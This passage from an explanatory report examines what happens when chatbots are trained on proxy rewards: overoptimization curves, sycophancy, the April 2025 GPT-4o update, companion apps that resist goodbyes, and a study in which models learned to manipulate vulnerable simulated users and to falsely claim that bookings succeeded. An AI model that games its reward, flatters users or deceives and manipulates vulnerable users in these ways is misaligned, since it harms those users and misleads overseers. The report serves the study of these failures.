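The score therefore has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. The share of this that is real benefit is

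variance of benefit / (variance of benefit + variance of noise) = 1/2

The user gains 1.25, which is half the gain in score but still 71 percent of the 1.77 that the company would achieve if it could measure the benefit directly. With 1,000 drafts, the score rises by 4.58 and the benefit by 2.29, so selecting from more drafts still helps the user.

Now suppose one answer in 100 also contains an exploit, a trick that adds between 20 and 1,000 points to the score and nothing to the benefit. An answer with an exploit scores higher than every answer without one. If several answers contain exploits, the one with the biggest exploit nearly always scores highest, so the top-scoring answer is no more helpful than an average one. In the last column of the table, exploits also reduce the user's benefit by 3 units.

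| Answers compared | Benefit without exploits | Chance that an exploit wins | Benefit with useless exploits | Benefit with harmful exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.25 | 15% | 1.06 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 63% | 0.65 | −1.25 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | over 99.9% | 0.01 | −2.99 |

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimizing a measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that the outcome of over-optimizing depends on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount (the tail of the error distribution).

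Validation studies are poor at detecting such errors. If only one answer in 10,000 contains an exploit, a study that scores 1,000 ordinary answers has a 90 percent chance of including none. It would find a correlation of about 0.71 between score and benefit, which is correct for ordinary answers but gives the company no information about the exploit.

### How far selection and training move a model

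Picking the best of n answers makes any given answer at most n times as likely as before. With 16 answers to pick from, an exploit found in one answer in 10,000 will reach users at most 16 times in 10,000. Unless the exploit is catastrophic, the benefit of better answers will outweigh the harm.

Researchers summarize the overall shift with the *KL divergence*. For each answer the new procedure gives, they take the logarithm of how many times more likely that answer has become, then average over all its answers. For best-of-n selection, the standard formula is

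KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, this distance is 0 for a single answer, 1.84 for 16 and 5.91 for 1,000. It grows slowly because every draft still comes from the original model.

Training can make a rare exploit common. Han and colleagues' run of about 10,000 steps, with four replies to each prompt, generated at least 40,000 replies. An exploit that appears in one of every 10,000 replies would turn up about four times in a run of that size, even if nothing made it more common. But each time the exploit earns a high score, an update makes the model more likely to produce it again, which gives later updates more chances to reward it, and it can end up in nearly every answer.

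### Overoptimization curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models based on GPT-3. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained other reward models, most of them much smaller, on its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model against each of these proxies and tracked how the original reward model scored the results.

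The proxy's score went on rising, while the judge's score rose at first and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the team found that these curves fitted the judge's score:

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α reflects how much early optimization helps, and β reflects how quickly further optimization reverses that gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The team chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

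Regressional failure alone can't explain the fall, because with normally distributed noise the true gain always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving them higher scores even after extra length has stopped helping.

Larger reward models and more training data made the decline less severe. Penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point, as Han and colleagues did, only had the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't raise the judge's score at any given distance, although the team warned that this result might depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further in KL divergence than best-of-n did for a similar improvement, so a company can't apply a KL limit that was safe for one method to the other.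 A small, targeted change can also alter behaviour a great deal while barely changing the KL divergence.

These experiments covered only part of the problem a wellbeing company faces. They measured the gap between a reward model and the judge whose choices it had learned from. The company has that gap, between predicted and actual mood ratings, and also a second gap, between mood ratings and wellbeing. Collecting fresh ratings during training helps only with the first. In a simplified analysis, Gao and colleagues found that splitting training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds β × d × log k to the judge's score. But if the judge itself rewards the wrong thing, a higher score doesn't show that wellbeing has improved.

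*Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper by Neth, cites later research on limiting the damage by combining several reward models or stopping training early. But reward models that all learned from mood ratings would still miss whatever the ratings miss. Han and colleagues' trial showed a similar divergence with real users, as hearts rose and helpfulness fell.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small error in a reward can have severe consequences when the reward is fully optimized. Its theorem covers rewards that give some credit for a step towards a goal as though the step were valuable in itself. Suppose a company gives a chatbot 100 points when a user achieves a goal, which takes about 50 days. Because planning helps people achieve things, the company also gives 5 points for each day the user makes a plan. A chatbot that keeps users planning forever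 earns 5 points a day, while one that gets them to their goals earns a little over 2.

Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not apply to more capable ones. Current models are far more capable, so the curves are better evidence that a peak exists than of where a company will find it.

### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

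A mood rating leaves out friendships, health and many other parts of wellbeing. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied what happens to the things a measure leaves out when an optimizer has limited resources.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The total value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the sum of the squares of the four values is capped at 100. The best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. But community wellbeing is extremely hard to measure, so the designers optimize only revenue and engagement. Each rises to about 7.1, diversity and wellbeing fall to zero, and the total is only 14.1.

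The paper's first theorem generalizes this. If everything people value uses up resources, and the optimizer settles at the highest possible proxy score, then everything the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible level. This is because if friendship were still above its minimum, the optimizer could shift a little time from friends to something that raises mood and get a higher score.

That isn't necessarily a disaster, because the omitted things might matter little. But the main theorem shows that, under two conditions, unlimited optimization of a fixed proxy eventually drives true value below any given level.

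- For any level of value, the set of affordable states at least that good is *compact*. Roughly, no one can keep changing the world in any direction without making it either unaffordable or worse than that level.
- At least one omitted feature can fall far enough to do the damage.

Neth objects that compactness is in one way too weak, and gives an example with two features, here relabelled as mood x and friendship y. Neither can go below zero, total value is x + y, and resources limit them to

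2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

An optimizer that maximizes only mood raises x to 4.25 and reduces y to 0, so the total is 4.25. If a user starts with 3 of each, their total falls from 6 to 4.25. If a second user starts with 2 of each, their total rises from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, but the second user ends up better off than before because friendship can't fall below zero.

The condition is also too strong, because it rules out any measure of value with a lowest possible score. WHO-5 scores can't go below 0, so the theorem wouldn't apply to a company that used the WHO-5 as its measure of value, even though optimizing the wrong proxy can still lower people's scores.

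Neth instead proposes a condition, *Actual Balance*. It holds when some feature that the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and any achievable state with that feature at its minimum would be worse than today. If the condition holds and the optimizer reaches the proxy's maximum, people end up worse off than they started. The condition is plausible for friendship, since few people would give up all their friends for any amount of good mood. It requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, not a precise scale of value.

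Neither result establishes how soon the harm begins, so training could help for a long time first. A chatbot also controls only part of a person's life. It can take up someone's evenings but usually can't eliminate their friendships, and Neth acknowledges that lack of control may prevent the worst outcome. The theorems therefore give a stronger reason to measure what the proxy omits than to predict how a particular training run will turn out.

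Neth also suggests weighing the burden of measuring the real goal against the loss from relying on the proxy. In the example, the best achievable total is 6.64, so maximizing mood loses 2.4 units compared with maximizing true value. If learning and pursuing the true value would use up less than that, it is worth doing. A user who began with 2 of each may still see no reason to complain, because maximizing mood leaves them 0.25 units better off than when they started.

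### Changing the proxy or stopping in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose either stopping the optimizer from affecting anything the proxy omits or regularly updating the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the time. They prove that under the second approach, each step improves true value if the optimizer wastes no resources and moves slowly enough between updates. Combining the two approaches can lead to the best achievable state.

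Neth replies that these remedies assume the original problem is already solved. To choose the right features at each step, designers must know how much each one contributes to true value, and if they could measure that, they would hardly need a proxy. Neth prefers the more modest rule of optimizing the best available proxy, stopping when things start getting worse, and then looking for a better one. The rule doesn't guarantee the best result, and it requires someone to notice the decline. Harm may appear late, and things may get worse for reasons unrelated to the optimizer.

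A chatbot company is better placed than most to follow this rule because it can run randomized trials. A trial with a month's follow-up can separate the effect of training from the effects of a bad winter or a recession, but it can't detect harm that takes a year to appear.

### Measuring the loss from deciding by proxy

The company might also use mood to decide which users should get a feature. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) defines *surrogate regret* as the average outcome under the best rule for the outcome, minus the average outcome under the best rule for the proxy.

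Suppose a coaching mode improves everyone's mood. It raises wellbeing by 0.05 SD for 80 percent of users and lowers it by 0.10 SD for the other 20 percent, and the company can tell the two groups apart. A rule based on mood gives the mode to everyone, for an average wellbeing gain of 0.02 SD. The best rule gives it only to those it helps, for an average gain of 0.04 SD across all users, so the surrogate regret is 0.02 SD. The regret would be zero if the mode moved mood and wellbeing in the same direction in every group.

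Agreement on direction isn't enough when places are limited. Suppose the company can offer human coaching sessions to half its users, and half its users live alone.

| Users | Effect on mood | Effect on WHO-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Live alone | +4 | +2 |
| Live with others | +3 | +3 |

Although the proxy has the right sign for everyone, choosing by mood raises the average WHO-5 score across all users by only 1 point, because it gives every place to people who live alone. Choosing at random would raise the average by 1.25 points, and giving the places to people who live with others would raise it by 1.5.

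Xu and colleagues show how to estimate these losses from trial data, even when the proxy and the outcome were measured in different volunteers. Other work calculates limits on the possible harm. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) derives the tightest possible bounds on a treatment's average effect on the outcome when researchers have data on the proxy. It leaves continuous outcomes to future research, so a company might have to reduce the WHO-5 to a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the score is below 50. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* gives similar bounds on the share of people a treatment harms.

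A proxy can also be useful without serving as the reward. *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward* (2026) considers an algorithm that repeatedly chooses between two actions but can observe only a few outcomes. In its example, the proxy shows only whether the current round's outcome will be informative, not which action is better. If the algorithm has to choose which outcomes to observe before it sees the proxy, its worst-case loss grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds divided by the number of outcomes it can observe. If it can choose after seeing the proxy, its loss stays bounded however long it runs.

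For a chatbot that gives advice, the proxy might be whether the user acted on it. The company could then spend its follow-up budget on users who did, because advice that people ignored probably had little effect. But this assumes that the version of the chatbot a user gets doesn't affect whether they act. If one version persuades more people to act, the users who acted on its advice may differ from those who acted on the other version's, and comparing the two groups would lose the benefit of randomly assigning users to versions.

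All these calculations of regret and harm compare existing options, such as coaching and no coaching. Training creates new options, and nobody has data on how the proxy relates to the outcome for them.

### When optimizing a proxy is safe enough

Suppose a company uses mood to predict each chatbot's effect on wellbeing, and the prediction is never wrong by more than 0.05 SD. The chatbot with the best prediction can then be at most 0.10 SD worse than the truly best one, because the company can overestimate the chatbot it picks by 0.05 SD and underestimate the best one by 0.05 SD. To rely on this bound, the company would need to know that the 0.05 SD limit holds for every chatbot the search could reach. Trials of past changes show how large the errors typically are, but a training run can find chatbots with unusually large errors.

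Choosing among ten finished versions usually meets this standard well enough if engineers built them for reasons other than raising the proxy and they belong to the class in which the company validated it. The main problem is that the winner will be less good than it looks, which the company can correct for. Picking the best of 16 answers is riskier, but it can make any answer at most 16 times as common, so rare exploits stay rare. The company should have people read the highest-scoring answers, because exploits will be concentrated there. If it then trains the model on the winning answers and repeats the process, the limit applies only to each round, and an answer can become far more than 16 times as common overall.

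Training directly on the mood rating is safe enough only up to the strength at which the company has measured users' wellbeing. A sensible first run would be short, keep the model's behaviour close to that of validated versions, and track what the rating most likely misses, such as time with friends. If wellbeing improves, the company can train a little harder and measure again. A higher mood rating isn't a reason to continue, because in Gao and colleagues' experiments the proxy's score kept rising after the judge's score had started to fall.

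The acceptable risk also depends on what the company stands to gain. In the trial of warm and cold chatbots, mood improved but emotional health did not detectably change. If that is typical, training on mood offers little benefit even when it works as intended, and a small chance of serious harm is enough to outweigh that benefit.

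## Flattery, dependence and manipulation in models trained on user approval

Some of the exploits a model can learn from training on user approval are easy to predict. Rewarding satisfaction can produce flattery, rewarding engagement can produce dependence, and rewarding reported mood can teach a model to influence what users report. The evidence is strongest for flattery.

### How approval rewards agreement

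Suppose a user tells a chatbot they plan to lend a brother most of their savings. One reply praises the user's generosity, and another asks what happens if the brother can't pay the money back. If 60 percent of raters prefer the praise, the reward model will score it about 0.4 points higher. Updates that favour the higher-scoring reply every time can amplify this small lead until nearly everyone gets praise, including the 40 percent who preferred the question. The result is *sycophancy*, flattery or unwarranted agreement that puts pleasing the user ahead of truth or good advice.

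Meta's data contain the same bias. The reward model that Han and colleagues trained on heart reactions sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely send a heart after a refusal. Removing such examples from the training data barely helped, so the team relied on a separate safety reward. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a user may be most open to flattery.

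Nie and colleagues found that users often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and click it only after getting a concrete answer. A model that predicts these clicks therefore scores a long answer higher than a question, even when the chatbot doesn't yet know enough to answer well.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, by combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. The changes affected how the model used feedback, memories of earlier conversations and recent data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

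The combined model did well in most offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and its ongoing research on emotional reliance was not yet part of that process. The company released the model on the basis of the good results, despite a few testers' unease.

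The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. The model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions in response, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

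OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs-up signal probably made the problem worse. This is the company's early diagnosis of its own mistake. Neither account compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs-up signal, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy that signal caused. The episode does show that a sycophantic model can pass an A/B test.

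The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem, because it counted the same kind of clicks that OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. OpenAI should also have checked the trained model against a measure that had played no part in its training. The quickest would have been a sycophancy test, in which testers describe a set of bad plans to the model and count how many it endorses. The expert testers' impressions were also independent of the reward, and they provided the only warning.

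In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot made people less satisfied with their social lives but left their emotional wellbeing unchanged. A trial that measured only mood might have missed the problem, even with a month's follow-up.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over a model's behaviour even when the A/B results are good. It also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is closer to wellbeing than a thumbs-up but is still a proxy, since a person may stay satisfied for months after a chatbot has talked them into a false belief.

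### How sycophantic current models are

If training on approval caused all sycophancy, a company could avoid sycophancy by not training on approval. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* by measuring sycophancy before and after the stage at which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. They used three models whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training.

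The researchers used three tests. SycEval counts how often a model gives up a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when the user pushes back. In an opinion test, users describe their views and then ask which of two positions the model supports. A model that chose at random would agree with them about half the time. ELEPHANT counts how often a model responding to requests for advice validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise. The table gives each model's score after it had learned from example replies, followed by the finished model's score.

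| Model | Gives up a correct answer | Shares the user's opinion | Social sycophancy (ELEPHANT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, 3 billion parameters | 53.4% → 42.6% | 91.8% → 91.7% | 76.6% → 74.5% |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 60.5% → 67.9% | 79.6% → 93.5% | 83.9% → 86.8% |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion | 50.9% → 45.7% | 84.8% → 93.5% | 74.5% → 74.0% |

Before preference training, the models were already about as sycophantic as the finished versions. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of OLMo's large rise on the opinion test came after a later training stage, which rewards answers that software can check, such as solutions to math problems.

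Developers therefore can't assume that a model is free of sycophancy because it has never learned from user approval. They need to measure sycophancy before training on approval, or they won't know how much that training added. But the finding doesn't rule out thumbs-up clicks as a cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy. The three models learned from fixed collections of reply pairs, whereas OpenAI used reactions from the public. The three models are also much smaller than the leading commercial models, which may score differently.

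The tests have weaknesses. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) criticizes SycEval for varying both the timing and the strength of the user's objections, which makes it hard to tell which one changed the answer. It also cites evidence that a model's score can change substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion, and that researchers usually rely on AI judges without checking them against people's perceptions. It describes an earlier experiment in which asking "are you sure?" reversed an average of 46 percent of answers across ten models and seven tasks.

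*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes research on personal advice in which AI systems approved of users' actions more often than humans did, even when those actions were unsafe or unethical.

### Engagement and the reluctance to say goodbye

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an unusually direct attempt to maximize engagement on Chai, an app for talking to invented characters. Chai trained a reward model on conversations from the app, labelling a reply engaging if the user kept talking after it and unengaging if it was among the last before the user left. Every conversation ends, so this method labels the last reply unengaging even if it solved the user's problem or told them to get some sleep.

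The chatbot drafted four replies to each message, and the reward model chose which one to send. The researchers also trained reward models on whether the user pressed a button to get a different reply. They compared the chatbot with each reward model to the same chatbot without one, using a separate group of new users for each.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
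|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Irvine and colleagues found that the fewest people returned a month later with the reward model that lengthened conversations most. Two measures of engagement can therefore favour different chatbots, and neither shows whether users were better off. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who talk for longer are enjoying themselves, and they didn't measure wellbeing. They also left the chatbot unchanged and only chose among its drafts, which optimizes against the measure far less than training would.

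Meta optimized one version of its character chatbots so heavily against a reward model that engagement fell. Nie and colleagues' reward model for user conversations rated the twelfth version's replies above the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65 percent. A second reward model, based on internal conversations, rated them higher only 43.7 percent of the time. In the A/B test, engagement depth was 2.9 percent lower than with the previous version, and the chatbot had started to overuse emojis. The team now tries to keep the first model's figure below 65 percent for each new version. This limit protects engagement, but it would not stop a version that kept people talking by making them feel guilty about leaving.

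Some companion apps make it harder for users to leave a conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play a user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye. They collected 200 responses from each app and looked for attempts to stop the user leaving, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at a secret or ignoring the goodbye. PolyBuzz used these tactics in 59 percent of its responses, Talkie in 57 percent, Replika in 31 percent, Character.ai in 26.5 percent and Chai in 13.5 percent. Flourish, the wellbeing app, never used them.

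These figures don't show that engagement training caused the behaviour. Chai, which had described its engagement methods in detail, had the lowest rate of the five apps that used the tactics. Many companions play fictional characters, and a model trained on a lot of romantic fiction may imitate a clingy lover without being rewarded for it. But a company that rewards its model for time spent has no reason to remove behaviour that increases it.

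To test how well manipulation works, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to an AI companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive a randomly assigned response. In a separate experiment, another 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Response to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app |
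|---|---|---|
| Accepts it | 0.23 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 70 |

People who got the "one more thing" response stayed out of curiosity rather than enjoyment. In a repeat of this comparison with 1,160 people, those who got the response were much more curious about what came next than those who got a plain goodbye, but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing more than the other group did. This resembles dependence on a small scale, but a few extra minutes aren't a harmful habit, and the experiments didn't follow anyone for longer.

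If a company screened for manipulative responses by checking whether they drive users away, it would catch those in which a character grabs the user's arm but miss those that hint at a secret. Such hints kept people longest and did not make them more inclined to quit.

### Influencing the mood rating

A model rewarded for high mood ratings can raise them by changing which users respond. This risk exists even though mood ratings seem safer than minutes of use, because users are at least reporting how they feel.

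Suppose that 80 of 100 users would rate their mood 7 out of 10 and the other 20 would rate it 3, for an average of 6.2. If the chatbot becomes so tedious for unhappy users that half of them leave before the question appears, the average rises to 6.6. Nobody feels better, but the gain is larger than the 0.3 points the company in the opening example took as a sign of success. If the model is trained only on rated conversations, training won't penalize the replies that drove those people away.

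This path is a prediction that follows from a general point. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a system trained to maximize a reward has an incentive to influence whatever produces it. When the reward comes from a person, this can lead to *manipulation*, which means using the person's weaknesses or false beliefs to get the rewarded response. This happened in the paper's experiments with thumbs-up feedback from simulated users.

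### Training on users who reward harm

Williams and colleagues began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the openings for about 128,000 conversations. Llama replied, and a third language model played the user and rated the reply. The highest-rated conversations counted as a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated as a thumbs-down.

The researchers then updated the chatbot with a method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single replies marked good or bad rather than from pairs of replies. They had the new version talk to more simulated users and repeated the cycle until the users' satisfaction stopped rising. Conversations lasted only one or two turns. The researchers set up four kinds of conversation in which they expected trouble.

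| Setting | What pleased the simulated user | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk: the user is tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence | Support for giving in | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking: the user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Not hearing about an error | Claim success, talk the user out of the trip, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
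| Advice: the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The experience of having tried it | Leave out the risks, so that the user goes ahead |
| Politics: the user's question reveals an opinion | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The original model had given mostly acceptable replies, although it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued. The researchers found similar changes in Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

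The booking setting shows why it matters when users are surveyed. A user who is falsely told that their ticket is booked will be satisfied at the end of the chat and angry at the airport. A survey a week later would detect that lie. It might not detect the harm in therapy conversations, where a user who has gone back to drugs may still be grateful for the support.

### Harm aimed at 2 percent of users

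Not everyone would reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. Most came across as independent and gave harmful encouragement poor ratings. The rest came across as gullible or too reliant on the chatbot, and rewarded the encouragement.

Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encourage them to do harmful things, while giving everyone else sensible advice. In one demonstration, two users with almost the same problem but different personalities got opposite replies. The result also held when the user descriptions differed in some way other than gullibility.

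The reward explains this outcome. A chatbot that never encouraged users would please 98 percent of them, but it can please the other 2 percent without annoying the rest only if it can tell the two groups apart. A commercial chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has plenty of information to do this, and OpenAI reported that memory had sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse.

Harm to a small group of users barely changes the average. Suppose training lowers the wellbeing of 2 percent of users by 0.5 SD and leaves everyone else unaffected. The average falls by 0.01 SD, and a trial would need about 157,000 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. If the company could identify the vulnerable users in advance and compare only them, about 63 in each group would be enough.

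### Why the usual safeguards fell short

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models standard public tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Even models trained on users who all rewarded harm often scored about the same as the original model, and when only 2 percent of therapy users had rewarded harm, there was no difference. This is probably because benchmark questions don't come from someone who sounds lonely and easily led, so they never trigger the behaviour. To find it, a company has to test the model on conversations like those it was trained on and compare its replies to different kinds of user.

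Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harm but improved the models' benchmark scores. A company that used both the safety examples and the benchmarks would have had stronger evidence of safety for a model that was still harmful.

Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, though unevenly. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about tickets, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of travelling, which is harder for a filter to detect. Training will still reward harmful behavior that the filter misses.

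The researchers also asked some models to write out their reasoning before replying, and these models nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user's wellbeing. Such reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply, but it is a warning for any company that plans to have an AI judge look for signs of care.

### How far the result carries over to real products

Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users' preferences themselves, so their experiments can't show how many real people would reward harm. They concede that the advice setting in particular is unrealistic. The models are small and now old. When the team used conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and produced no more harm than training on one or two turns, so the experiments provide little evidence about manipulation that builds up over weeks.

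Williams and colleagues cite a related study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human raters' choices led models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions. Meta's heart experiment and the GPT-4o update both involved feedback from the public and produced behaviour the developers didn't want.

Neither case showed a chatbot singling out vulnerable users, but a count of hearts over a million prompts or an A/B test that looked only at totals could not have detected this. Yang and colleagues found that sycophancy often comes from earlier stages of training, but that doesn't explain the results in therapy talk, because the same model gave sensible advice there before it was trained on feedback. Training on user feedback has therefore been shown to produce targeted manipulation in simulation, while the same effect in commercial products is plausible but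 unproven.

### When users are right to want warmth and agreement

User approval can reflect real improvements as well as exploits. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users also had good reasons to prefer the later versions of Meta's character chatbots. Over 15 versions, the share of preachy replies fell from about 25 percent to under 18 percent, and needless refusals in user conversations fell from over 20 percent to under 5 percent.

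Anderson and colleagues note that people complained when ChatGPT affirmed them too much and complained again when it became cold. The paper's definition of sycophancy separates emotional support from endorsement. A chatbot can acknowledge that a breakup hurts without agreeing that the other person deserves revenge. Many sycophancy scores blur this distinction. ELEPHANT, for example, counts emotional validation towards a model's sycophancy score even when the user has good reason to want it.

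A model can also be right to change its answer when a user objects. SycEval separately records cases where an objection leads a model to replace a wrong answer with a correct one. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that efforts to reduce sycophancy should preserve this ability. A test that counts every changed answer as sycophancy would favor a chatbot that never gives way, even when the user has spotted a real mistake.

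Warmth and sycophancy can be hard to separate. A 2026 paper in *Nature*, cited in *Pander Score* (2026), reports that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. But in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic replies had similar effects whether their tone was warm or neutral, which suggests that a company should worry more about what a chatbot endorses than about its tone.

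To tell justified agreement from flattery, the company needs to know whether the user was right. Suppose two chatbots each endorse 90 percent of sound plans, but the first also endorses 80 percent of unsound ones and the second only 20 percent. If nine in ten of users' plans are sound, the first chatbot will agree with users 89 percent of the time and the second 83 percent. These overall rates are similar, but the first chatbot is four times as likely to endorse an unsound plan.

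## Designing a trial that tests the proxy under training

The most direct way to find out how hard a company can train on mood ratings is to train several chatbots at different strengths, randomly assign users to them and measure the users' wellbeing. Two earlier studies each did part of this. Han and colleagues trained models with three different weights on heart reactions and tested them on real users, but didn't measure wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues measured wellbeing at five levels of warmth, but they set the warmth themselves, so the models couldn't learn unexpected ways of raising a rating. The protocol proposed below combines these studies' methods with standards from medical trials, but it is not established practice.

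1. Fix the outcome, the intervention class and the pass mark.
2. Train several versions of the chatbot that differ only in how strongly training rewards high mood ratings.
3. Try each version on simulated users, then on a few hundred volunteers.
4. Randomly assign consenting users to one of the versions or to a control for four weeks.
5. Measure mood and wellbeing at the start, on day 28 and on day 90.
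6. Find the strength at which wellbeing stops rising with mood.

### What to fix in advance

The main outcome is the WHO-5 score on day 28, alongside the Lubben scale and a measure of dependence. The intervention class is a training recipe, for example "this family of models, trained on this mood question, up to this strength". Defining the class in advance, as Schultzberg advises, stops the company from later limiting it to its successes.

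Two pass marks are reasonable. Under a benefit mark, a version passes if the whole 95 percent confidence interval for its effect on the WHO-5 lies above zero. Under a no-harm mark, it passes if the interval rules out a loss of more than 0.05 SD, or about 1 point. A company that wants to say its chatbot improves people's lives needs the benefit mark. The no-harm mark is enough if the company only wants a more pleasant product, but it has to declare that choice before it sees the results.

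The company should also write down what its earlier trials predict. If a one-point increase in mood was associated with a 0.02 SD increase in wellbeing in those trials, a version that raises mood by 4 points should raise wellbeing by 0.08 SD. The new trial then shows whether that relationship still holds after training.

### Training at rising strength

The control group should get a model trained the same way, but with a weight of zero on mood. If it got the current product instead, the comparison would mix the effect of the mood reward with the effect of everything else in the new training run. Han and colleagues used a zero-weight baseline and checked that each trained version's average reply length stayed within 2 percent of the baseline's, so longer replies couldn't explain the extra hearts. Each of their runs took 256 high-end processors one to two days, so training a control and four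 other versions would occupy the same cluster for five to ten days.

The strengths have to extend past the point where wellbeing stops rising, or the trial can't find that point. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer some help with choosing the range. They prove, in a simplified model, that training can improve the true quality of replies by at most

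gain = σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of quality among possible replies, K is the KL divergence from the starting model, M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and p is the share of possible replies that suit a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, moving the model further can't raise the limit on quality and may make replies worse. With p set at 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, the most in their experiments, that threshold is a K of 8.7. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the threshold only to 11.0 and the limit on quality by 12 percent.

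Nobody knows p for a real chatbot, and Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges, so the formula can't predict when wellbeing will peak. But it suggests that collecting more mood ratings will make only a little more training safe. Gao and colleagues also found that larger language models reached their best true score at about the same KL divergence as smaller ones, so a company may be able to test the spacing of its trial arms in a small pilot on a smaller model first.

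One training run may produce a model that exploits the proxy in a way that another run at the same optimization strength doesn't. Adding users doesn't reduce this variation between runs, because they all talk to the same model. The company should train at least two models at each strength and split the arm's users between them. If the models have clearly different effects on wellbeing, the training method isn't predictable enough to approve, even if the average effect looks good.

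### Cheaper arms from a single trained model

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, describe a way to get many strengths from one training run. A language model gives every possible next word a score before choosing one. Their method runs the original and the trained model side by side and blends the scores:

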